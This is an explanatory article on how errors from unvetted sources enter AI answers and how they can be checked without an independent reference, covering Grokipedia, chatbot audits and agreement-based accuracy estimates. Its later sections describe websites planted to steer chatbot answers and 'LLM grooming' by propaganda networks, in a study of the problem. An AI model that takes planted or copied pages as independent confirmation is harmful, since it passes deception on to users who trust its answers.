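# Checking AI answers when no independent reference exists: reviewers, communities and readers

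## What does it mean to check an AI answer without an independent reference?

Many people now get facts from AI systems that write an answer instead of sending the user to someone else's page. Chatbots search the web and summarise the results. Google has put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search page since 2024, the Miami Herald reported. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles a language model writes and revises. These are all knowledge systems, meaning AI systems that answer factual questions or write reference text. They draw heavily on unvetted sources, which are pages and documents whose reliability no one has judged.

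The usual way to check an AI answer is to compare it with an independent reference, a record of the fact that comes from neither the AI output nor the sources behind it. Often no such record exists, or the apparent one turns out to come from the AI output or those same sources. Checkers then use weaker tests, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### A wrong date that looks right

In an invented example, an AI-written encyclopedia article says a small-town rowing club was founded in 1887. The article cites the town's tourist site, which gives the same year, as do a regatta programme and a feature in the local paper. But all three took the year from one blog post, and the blogger got it from the date on the front of the boathouse, which a boat-builder put up seven years before the club existed. The club's minute book, in the county archive, begins in 1894.

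The claim is false, even though it has three other properties that people often confuse with truth and with each other. It is supported, because the cited source contains it. It is consistent with the rest of the article, which repeats 1887 in the fact box and mentions a centenary in 1987. Several sources also agree on it.

A support check compares the article with the cited page, so it can catch only mistakes that arose between the two. It can't catch the blogger's mistake, which happened earlier. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a 2022 warning from the team behind GopherCite, a model that answers with word-for-word quotes from documents, that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". The same paper cites an experiment in which the correlation between whether an answer was correct and whether it was supported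 was only 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match.

An AI answer can also be correct when its linked sources don't let a reader verify it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for The New York Times, covering 4,326 Google searches. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% of the time with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify through the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that answers that were both correct and verifiable through their links fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

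A citation can mislead even when it links to a real page. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citations from ten search-connected models with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the citing sentence distorted the page. Separately, 27.1% of citations went to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that represented pages more accurately tended to choose less suitable sources. GPT-5 misrepresented the page in 42.3% of its citations and used unsuitable sources in 8.0%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 12.3% and 30.1%. Checking only whether an answer matches the cited page would therefore miss unsuitable sources.

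Consistency is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the absence of contradictions proves very little. An article that works everything out from one wrong date will still be consistent.

Agreement between the tourist office, the regatta organisers and the newspaper would be strong evidence if each had gone to the archive. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the term "evidence root" for the original source of a document's information. They looked at 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed a check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited pages led back to a single root. A user who counted the links in those answers would have overestimated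 the evidence for them.

### How the system writes its answer

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly making that prediction and adding a little more text. In retrieval, which happens before the writing, the system uses the question to search for documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the model's predictions depend on those documents as well as on its training. The answer usually links to some of the documents.

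Nothing in this procedure makes a false sentence read differently from a true one. "The club began in 1887" and "the club began in 1894" are equally good English, and a passage with the wrong year pushes the model towards that year. Retrieval makes models less likely to produce fluent statements that no source supports, but they still do so, according to surveys cited in *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant for people with failing memories.

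A model can add citations after it has written a claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a study which found that, in up to 57% of citations, the model had written from its training and then attached a document that matched superficially. *Cited but Unused* (2026) explains that the usual citation measures test how well a passage supports a claim, not whether the model took the claim from it.

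Wikipedia's editors have met an extreme form of this. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026), an article in the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reports that a 1975 paper about lorazepam and sexual disorders was cited in an article about a fish. ChatGPT had learned the pattern that encyclopedia articles link to PubMed, an index of medical papers, and supplied some links. The error was easy to spot because the cited paper had nothing to do with fish, whereas a plausible wrong date would not stand out in this way.

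### Circular sourcing

The pages about the rowing club copied a blog. The trouble is worse when the encyclopedia is itself the place where the mistake began, because the copies then come back as evidence for it. This is circular sourcing: a claim appears to gain confirmation from a source that took it from the claim's own origin. It usually goes like this:

1. Someone adds a claim to an encyclopedia article without a source.
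2. A journalist in need of a quick fact copies the claim and does not mention the encyclopedia.
3. An editor who wants a citation for the claim finds the journalist's article and adds it as a footnote.
4. Other writers find a footnoted claim and a respectable newspaper that agrees with it, and they repeat it.

In March 2009, someone edited Wikipedia to say that Casio introduced its F-91W digital watch in 1991. The correct date was June 1989. The BBC, The Guardian and Bloomberg repeated the error, according to Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents. "Citogenesis" is a webcomic's joke name for the loop in which publications repeat an error from Wikipedia and are then cited as evidence for it. Enquiries to primary sources kept confirming 1989, but the BBC is normally a reliable source, so its article made the wrong year hard to remove. Vintage watch enthusiasts got the date corrected in June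 2019. By then, a local American television station had published a piece about the error that Wikipedia's editors could cite.

Wikipedia's page "Wikipedia is not a reliable source" forbids editors from citing Wikipedia or websites that mirror it, "because this is circular sourcing". The rule works when editors can see the copying, but if a newspaper doesn't say where it found a date in a product's history, they can't tell whether it copied the date from Wikipedia or called the manufacturer.

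Knowledge systems can also copy from one another. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts. A reader who checks one of those entries against Wikipedia may well be comparing a copy with its original.

### No record, a borrowed record, an expensive record

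People say "there is nothing to check it against" about three different situations, and the rowing club could be in any of them. The remedy for one does not work for the others.

If a meeting's minute book has burned and nobody living remembers the meeting, no record of it exists. *REMORA* gives the everyday example of what someone said in the user's own kitchen. Searching cannot settle such a claim. The system can decline to answer, or it can give the claim with its source. *REMORA*'s design links every stored memory to its origin and scores correct refusals as well as correct answers. Occasionally people can make a new record by interviewing a witness or measuring the thing itself.

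If a search finds only the blog and its copies, a record exists but it is not independent. More searching of the same kind will produce more copies. It helps to trace each page to its original source, count each source once, and then look for a record that somebody made separately. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles, software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, which is a lower bound on the true share.

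They then gave language models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the news reports provided. After one report, the small model Llama 3.2 labelled 6% of the claims true. After three identical reprints under different outlets' names, it labelled 71% true. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every claim true when the three reports used different wording. Adding a note that all three were rewrites of one story reduced that to 36%.

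Counting original sources instead of reports works if someone can tell which reports are copies. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, Metales and colleagues showed the models just one report from each group of copies, and phi4's acceptance of copied falsehoods fell from around 60% to 9%. But when a language model rewrote 200 articles, comparing the wording didn't link any of them to its rewrite. Another method, which counts the names in a report that are missing from an earlier similar one, caught most of the machine rewrites but only 17% of the reworked stories that occur naturally in the news. So the rowing club's three pages, each worded differently, might well be counted as three sources.

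An independent record may exist but take too much work to consult for every claim. A checker could travel to an archive to confirm one date in a minute book, but nobody could do that for all of Google's answers, since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to the Miami Herald. The remedy is to check a random sample properly. A checker who looks up 200 random claims and finds 18 wrong can estimate the error rate at about 9%, give or take 4 points.

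To check larger numbers of answers, researchers use a model as the judge and check its judgments by hand. Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 samples for each of the judge's five tasks. The judge's agreement with the majority label ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model to judge support, then combined the results with a hand-verified accuracy rate for both judges. These methods produce an error rate for the system as a whole. The rowing club's date could still be wrong, and a sample that didn't include it wouldn't reveal the error.

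### Who could do the checking

The people and programs that might apply these remedies differ in what they can compare an answer with and what they stand to gain or lose.

- The developer sees most of the machinery. It can compare an answer with the documents that the system fetched and with test questions whose answers it knows, and it can change the search itself. That power matters: Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. Accuracy wins customers, but corrections cost money and a published error rate can embarrass. Google's reply to the Oumi figures, as The Decoder reported, was that the study had "serious holes".
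- Another model can compare the answer with the same passages, with a fresh search or with its own training. It is cheap and has nothing at stake, so the interests that count are those of whoever runs it. Its weakness is correlated errors, mistakes that several sources, models or reviewers tend to make on the same items. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents with a common model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than three separate messages suggest.
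- A paid reviewer can open the cited pages and go on looking for as long as the pay covers it. Payment per item would reward haste. Hourly pay removes that incentive, though not every reason to hurry. The founder of OKA, an organisation that pays translators to write Wikipedia articles and has them check the text against the cited sources, told 404 Media, for *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*, that some of the bad cases involved unusually high output for the hours worked. He put it down to individual enthusiasm.
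- Professionals such as doctors bring training, experience and the literature of their field, and they answer for mistakes with their reputation and sometimes their licence. The literature is not always independent either. Fortune (2026) described the chain in medicine, where reviews build on trials and guidelines build on reviews, so that a fabricated study near the start passes into the advice at the end.
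- A volunteer community can pool many people's books, archives and private collections; in the Casio case it was watch enthusiasts who got the date right. Volunteers gain a better reference work and the respect of their peers. They pay in time, and presumably spend it on what interests them, which is good for famous watches and less good for rowing clubs. How much they can do also depends on the system, since Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections but not edit.
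- The reader has the answer, the links and whatever he or she already knew, which is often little, or there would have been no need to ask. A wrong answer hurts the reader first. Even so, Seo and colleagues note that users rarely open the cited pages, and *New sources of inaccuracy* adds that they may assume AI text works like a traditional information source.
- The person written about may hold the only independent reference there is, and is also the least neutral checker. Larry Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, a review by one of Wikipedia's founders, went through the encyclopedia's 5,901-word article about himself and gave it a C. Some errors came from bad sources. Others had no source that he could see, including a statement that his family was only nominally religious. On that point few people could contradict him. On another, whether he had opposed unrestricted open editing at Wikipedia, he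 was correcting journalists as well as the machine, and he had a side in the argument. Sanger suggested that the system list the points it is unsure of and put them as interview questions to people who know the subject. That would create records where none exist, though someone would still have to judge the answers.

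## How do errors from unvetted sources get into AI answers?

An AI system with web search finds pages, selects some, combines their contents into a text and adds citations. Errors can enter at any of these steps. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old a rowing club is. The search may return a tourist site with the wrong year and miss the club's minute book, which exists only on paper. Even if an archive has put a catalogue entry for the book online, the model may use the tourist site instead. It may also confuse the club with another of the same name, or give the right year but link to a page that doesn't contain it. All of these answers look alike to the reader, because each is a sentence with a link.

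### Finding and choosing pages

Technical problems sometimes keep the best page out of an AI's search. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, an election reference site with a team of about 90, blocked ChatGPT until October 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. In Duncan and Schaul's tests for The Washington Post, ChatGPT's top source in September was the Ballot Brief, a site where one man uses AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates.

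When news is breaking, there may not be a reliable page about it yet. In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began putting questions about false claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before it published its own articles on those claims. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It had relied on fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks, and linked to them as evidence.

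An outdated page is harder to guard against than a fake one because it was once right and may come from a respectable source. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Harrison describes an error about Steven Pruitt, who has made more edits to the English Wikipedia than anyone else. Grokipedia listed him as working for a company he had left more than a year earlier. His LinkedIn profile still named the old job, and Pruitt admits he is lazy about updating it.

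Full Fact later put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week, a rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

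### Merging pages into one statement

The simplest merging errors happen when people share a name. Duncan and Schaul found that the Ballot Brief had combined two men named Robert Garcia, both running for office in California, into one profile. Each fact in such a profile can be true of one of the people and come from a sound source, so checking the facts one at a time against their sources won't reveal the error.

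Errors are harder to see when pages conflict. A model that finds 1887 on the tourist site and 1894 in the archive catalogue could report both years with their sources. It could also pick one. If it picks the year that appears on more pages, it will choose the one that has been copied, as often happened in the tests by Metales and colleagues. Or it could write that the club began in 1887 and took its present form in 1894. That sentence reads well and has a source for each year, but the sequence of events it describes never happened.

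An ordinary list of search results would have shown two different years, so even a reader who knew nothing about rowing could tell that at least one page was wrong and look further. When the model combines the pages into one sentence, it hides the disagreement, which was the only sign of error a non-expert could have used. Opening a link may not reveal the disagreement, since each page supports its own part of the sentence.

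Full Fact found a similar blend of figures in its daily test, when it asked models how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210, and the fact-checkers had to reconstruct how it got this number. As TRT Haber explains, Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July. Both figures and the subtraction were correct, but the total included 1 August, so the result covered January to June plus one day in August.

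In the same test, some answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Most people ask only once, so they wouldn't notice the disagreement. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

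Sanger saw a similar weakness in Grokipedia's article about him. He thought the system lacked the judgment to question a source, particularly when another source contradicted it.

### Attaching the citation

The final step can undermine a correct claim or make a bad one look credible. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles that many of them copy. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist added that her father died in May 2021. That claim may be right, but its citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which was published while he was still alive and doesn't mention his death.

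Copying can also remove good citations. Grokipedia's article on the word "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia listed 22 references and Grokipedia listed none. In an otherwise copied article on the military idea of the "culminating point", Grokipedia cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. Human checkers make mistakes too. PolitiFact wrongly said Grokipedia had made an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony, and later removed the passage.

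### What Grokipedia cites

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) measured how common poor sources are in Grokipedia, which single cases can't show. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, just after the launch, they downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8% of the total, and matched them by title with the English Wikipedia of 28 October. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikipedia's commercial arm, but did this research independently.

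To measure copying, researchers cut each article into short overlapping passages, used a model to represent each passage's meaning as numbers, and compared the numbers. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.90, where 1 means identical. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of them also contained word-for-word copies. One, about an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's typing error "Commissioned on 1996". Yet Grokipedia linked to Wikipedia and its sister sites in only 445 citations, about one in 100,000.

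To judge source quality, they used a list in which Wikipedia's editors grade 880 websites whose reliability has often come up in discussion.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

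The gap between Grokipedia and Wikipedia was widest in the articles where Grok wrote the most. Among articles without the adaptation notice, 11.7% cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. On controversial topics, Grokipedia's figure was 21.7%. Its article "Clinton body count", on the conspiracy theory linking Bill and Hillary Clinton to a series of deaths, cites the conspiracy website InfoWars twice without any comment on its reliability.

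Judging sources by a list that Wikipedia's editors made favors Wikipedia, and the list is disputed. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, notes that Sanger wants Wikipedia to accept The Epoch Times as a reliable source. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings that combine several expert assessments of news sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations going to sites scoring 0.2 or less was three times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but it was still only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations. Neither the editors' list nor the outside ratings cover most of the sources that the two encyclopedias use. The comparison also measures the reputation of websites, so it can't show what share of claims are false.

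Grokipedia cited the Grok chatbot's account on X 232 times and linked 1,050 times to conversations that X users had held with Grok and made public. The opening section of its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites one in which the user begins by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply ended with a warning that some of the dirt was speculative, but the sentence in Grokipedia has no such warning. Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", in which a user prompts a model to produce a text on another site and the same model, or a related one, then cites that text in an encyclopedia.

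Grokipedia rarely cites Grok's own output. According to the publication Indicator, Grokipedia cited sites that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly 2.6 million times, or 6.0% of all its citations. That implies a total of about 43 million citations, of which roughly one in 34,000 links to Grok's own output. Even one such link can mislead an article's readers, but citations to poor outside sources are far more common.

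Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 matched pairs of heavily edited articles with nearly 600,000 citations. They found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content and publications from think tanks and campaigning organisations. The later study classified each cited work, while the earlier one counted by website. The difference could therefore come from the method or the choice of articles, or Grokipedia's mix of sources may have changed since its launch.

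### Thirty-two errors about one journalist

Counting sources shows where errors are likely, and someone who knows the facts can count the errors directly. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) did so for Grokipedia's two articles about him. Adair created PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University.

One article combined the journalist's life with the baseball career of Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. According to the article, the journalist spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then earned a degree, went into journalism and won a Pulitzer Prize. He found more errors in it than he could count. The other article was only about him, and he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

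Only seven of the 32 errors were hallucinations, which Adair defines as details that Grok seemed to have made up. They included an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began by checking statements in the race for mayor of Tampa. The other 25 were errors of other kinds. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, had already urged people to stop assuming that AI errors are hallucinations. Preventing a model from inventing details would not stop it from repeating errors in its sources or misreading accurate pages.

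Wikipedia's article on Adair has about 700 words and, he writes, no errors. Grokipedia's article borrows heavily from it, so the mistakes must have come from the rewriting and the added material. Adair did find some value in the additions. In his view, Wikipedia's article dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work, while Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that. His audit covers only one case, but few other people could have spotted all 32 mistakes.

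### Audits of news and election answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised a much larger check of chatbots. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing faults, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. These shares total 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both kinds of fault. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

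The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for an audience, and they want regulators to act against those products' faults. But they reported progress too. According to the EBU, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier, similar BBC test to 37% in the BBC's later results. In the later results, the share was around a third for Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity and around half for Gemini.

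The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026.

Other organisations tested newer versions before the American midterms. A nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports its October results. Overall, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. On voting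 questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results.

The difference between the EBU's 20% and the 5.1% doesn't measure improvement, because the questions, products and definitions of an error all differ. A harder task produced much worse results in the same month. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for a guide to the ballot at an address in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't name the congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so about 41% of all guides had the right district.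 Full Fact's daily test found mostly correct answers and good resistance to well-known falsehoods. So chatbots seem to have become fairly dependable on facts that appear correctly on many web pages, but are much less so on facts specific to one address or to last month's news.

### Pages planted for chatbots

So far the bad pages have mostly been careless or old, but people also publish pages to influence AI answers. Less than two weeks before the election, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), the Beacon has published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code, which software reads and visitors rarely see,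 labels them as news articles.

The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive race. They are among 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified as a group. NPR couldn't find out who runs them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement. The Beacon deceives readers by presenting a political advertisement as a local newspaper, but every statement in it might be accurate. ChatGPT's answer would therefore pass a check of whether the Beacon supports it.

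The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in *ChatGPT почав використовувати Grokipedia Ілона Маска як джерело* that propaganda networks, including Russian ones, generate large numbers of false pages so that AI systems will pick them up and make them look legitimate. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

When a chatbot cites such a page, planting may be only part of the explanation. The chatbot may also have found little else on the question. Full Fact's first trial offers some evidence for this. When its staff repeated their questions after publishing a fact check, some of the models that had been wrong gave correct answers, often citing the new article. Several models still gave wrong answers.

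In The Washington Post's election tests, a shortage of good pages can't account for the differences between chatbots, so the way each one selects sources must matter as well. Every chatbot received the same request, and good pages did exist, since Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations. Copilot, however, cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Ballotpedia was blocking ChatGPT, which could help explain that 22%, but the figure fell to 4% after The Post told OpenAI of the results. Claude later began linking to the Ballot Brief often, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

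The two causes need different fixes. Developers can exclude planted sites once somebody has identified them, as VisionHeight did. Where good pages are scarce, excluding bad ones leaves the chatbot with nothing to use, so someone has to write a reliable page and let chatbots read it.

### AI pages as sources for other AI systems

Ben Torres Ezrick, founder of The Ballot Brief, built the site with AI and hoped that chatbots would use it. He wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but chatbots used the site and repeated its mistakes. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to Duncan and Schaul. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because another small site, with AI-generated content, had made the same mistake. That site's owner, who was surprised that ChatGPT had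 cited him at all, has since corrected his page.

The founder of another AI-built election site, Smarter.Vote, thinks chatbots use the site so much because it cites its sources. If he is right, citations, which help readers check a page, can also help get a page that nobody has checked into AI answers. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment.

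Grokipedia is the largest case with a published count. In March 2026, Law found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia in a database of AI prompts and answers kept by Ahrefs, the marketing-data company where he works (*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, 2026). Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but about 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to those visits, AI products cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Most of the citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. A claim in a leading question put to Grok could therefore pass into Grokipedia, and then into a ChatGPT answer that links only to Grokipedia.

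The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia accounted for only one or two in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's daily citations, Storyboard18 reported. By April, Grokipedia's visibility in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT had dropped heavily, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026).

Averages of this kind don't show which subjects the citations appear under. When The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's current model, unreliable information from Grokipedia turned up mainly in answers on little-known or specialised subjects, bzh.life reports. It included doubtful claims about links between large companies and the office of Iran's supreme leader. Readers have few other pages to compare with answers on such subjects.

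## What can agreement and disagreement alone reveal about accuracy?

When no reference exists, a checker can still compare answers with each other. Several models or people can judge the same claims, or one model can answer the same question ten times. Statisticians worked on this problem long before chatbots, often for doctors whose diagnoses no one could verify. They found that the pattern of agreement can be enough to calculate how accurate each judge is. The most important assumption behind this calculation is that judges make their mistakes independently, and AI models often violate it.

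### Three checkers and no answer key

Suppose that checkers A, B and C each label the same long list of claims as true or false, and nobody knows the right labels. Assume that their errors are symmetric, meaning each checker is wrong equally often about true claims and false ones. Assume also that their errors are independent, so when A gets a claim wrong, B and C are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

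Let a be a checker's accuracy, the share of labels that are right. With only two possible labels, A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(A and B agree) = a(A) × a(B) + (1 − a(A)) × (1 − a(B))

The formula becomes simpler with b = 2a − 1, which is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. Since a = (1 + b)/2, the formula turns into:

P(A and B agree) = (1 + b(A))(1 + b(B))/4 + (1 − b(A))(1 − b(B))/4 = (1 + b(A) × b(B))/2

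Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives b(A) × b(B). Three checkers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown values of b.

Say that A and B agree on 74% of the claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels out B and C:

b(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

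That makes b(A) 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. Calculating these three accuracies doesn't require looking up any claims.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Three checkers who are usually wrong can agree with each other exactly as often as three who are usually right, so no amount of agreement data can separate the two cases. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) discuss such mirror-image solutions in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*. One of their remedies is to require that a checker be more likely to pick the right category than any particular wrong one. Here it is enough to assume that one of the three checkers beats chance. That assumption is usually safe, but less so when the questions concern popular misconceptions.

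Two checkers would not be enough to determine each one's accuracy from their agreement rate alone. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits accuracies of about 85% each.

The symmetry assumption is easier to drop. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of methods for medicine, Walter and Irwig (1988) give each checker one error rate for true cases and another for false ones. Three checkers therefore have six error rates, and the share of true cases is a seventh unknown. Their yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, so three checkers are again the minimum.

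### When two of them make the same mistakes

Now suppose that A and B share some of their errors, perhaps because both rely on the same blog. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, and C still makes independent mistakes, so each agrees with C as often as before. But if A and B are both wrong on just 7.5% of the claims, instead of the 2% expected by chance, they agree with each other on 85%.

The product for A and B rises from 0.48 to 0.70, and b(A)² becomes 0.70 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.93. A's estimated accuracy is now 98%.

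| Checker | Real accuracy | Estimate when all errors are independent | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The shared errors make A and B look better than they are and C look worse. In a study of medical tests, Torrance (1994) also found that the method underestimates the error rates of tests that depend on each other and overestimates those of any independent test in the group. Someone who used the estimates for A, B and C to drop the weakest checker would drop C, the only independent one.

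The problem can't be detected from these agreement rates. If A and B agreed on more than 87.5% of the claims, the formula would put A's accuracy above 100%, which would be a warning, but 85% produces a believable result. A fourth checker helps because four checkers form six pairs, which give six agreement rates for estimating only four accuracies. Walter and Irwig suggest using such extra data to test whether the model fits. The test could still miss an error that all four checkers share.

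An example from Walter and Irwig shows how hard it is to distinguish accurate reviewers from reviewers who make the same mistakes. Three radiologists had examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. From the pattern of agreement alone, Walter and Irwig estimated that two of the radiologists missed 24% and 25% of real cases and that the third missed 36%. The third may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria. But they note that the pattern could also have arisen because the other two made the same mistakes.

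If two checkers, A and B, disagree on 15% of true-or-false claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 15% and the worse of the two is wrong on at least 7.5%. This minimum holds whether or not their errors are independent. Their agreement on the other claims doesn't set a maximum on error, because both can give the same wrong answer.

### The general method

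In practice, reviewers rarely choose only between true and false. A reviewer might grade a claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and confuse the first two grades often but almost never the first and the last. Dawid and Skene (1979) gave the general method for such cases in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

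As Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a page from the manual of a statistics program, sets it out, the model has three parts: the hidden true category of each item, how common each category is, and a table for each rater. The table gives the probability of every possible rating for each true category. The calculation goes in rounds:

1. Guess the true category of every item, for instance by majority vote.
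2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's table of errors.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each category is for each item, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

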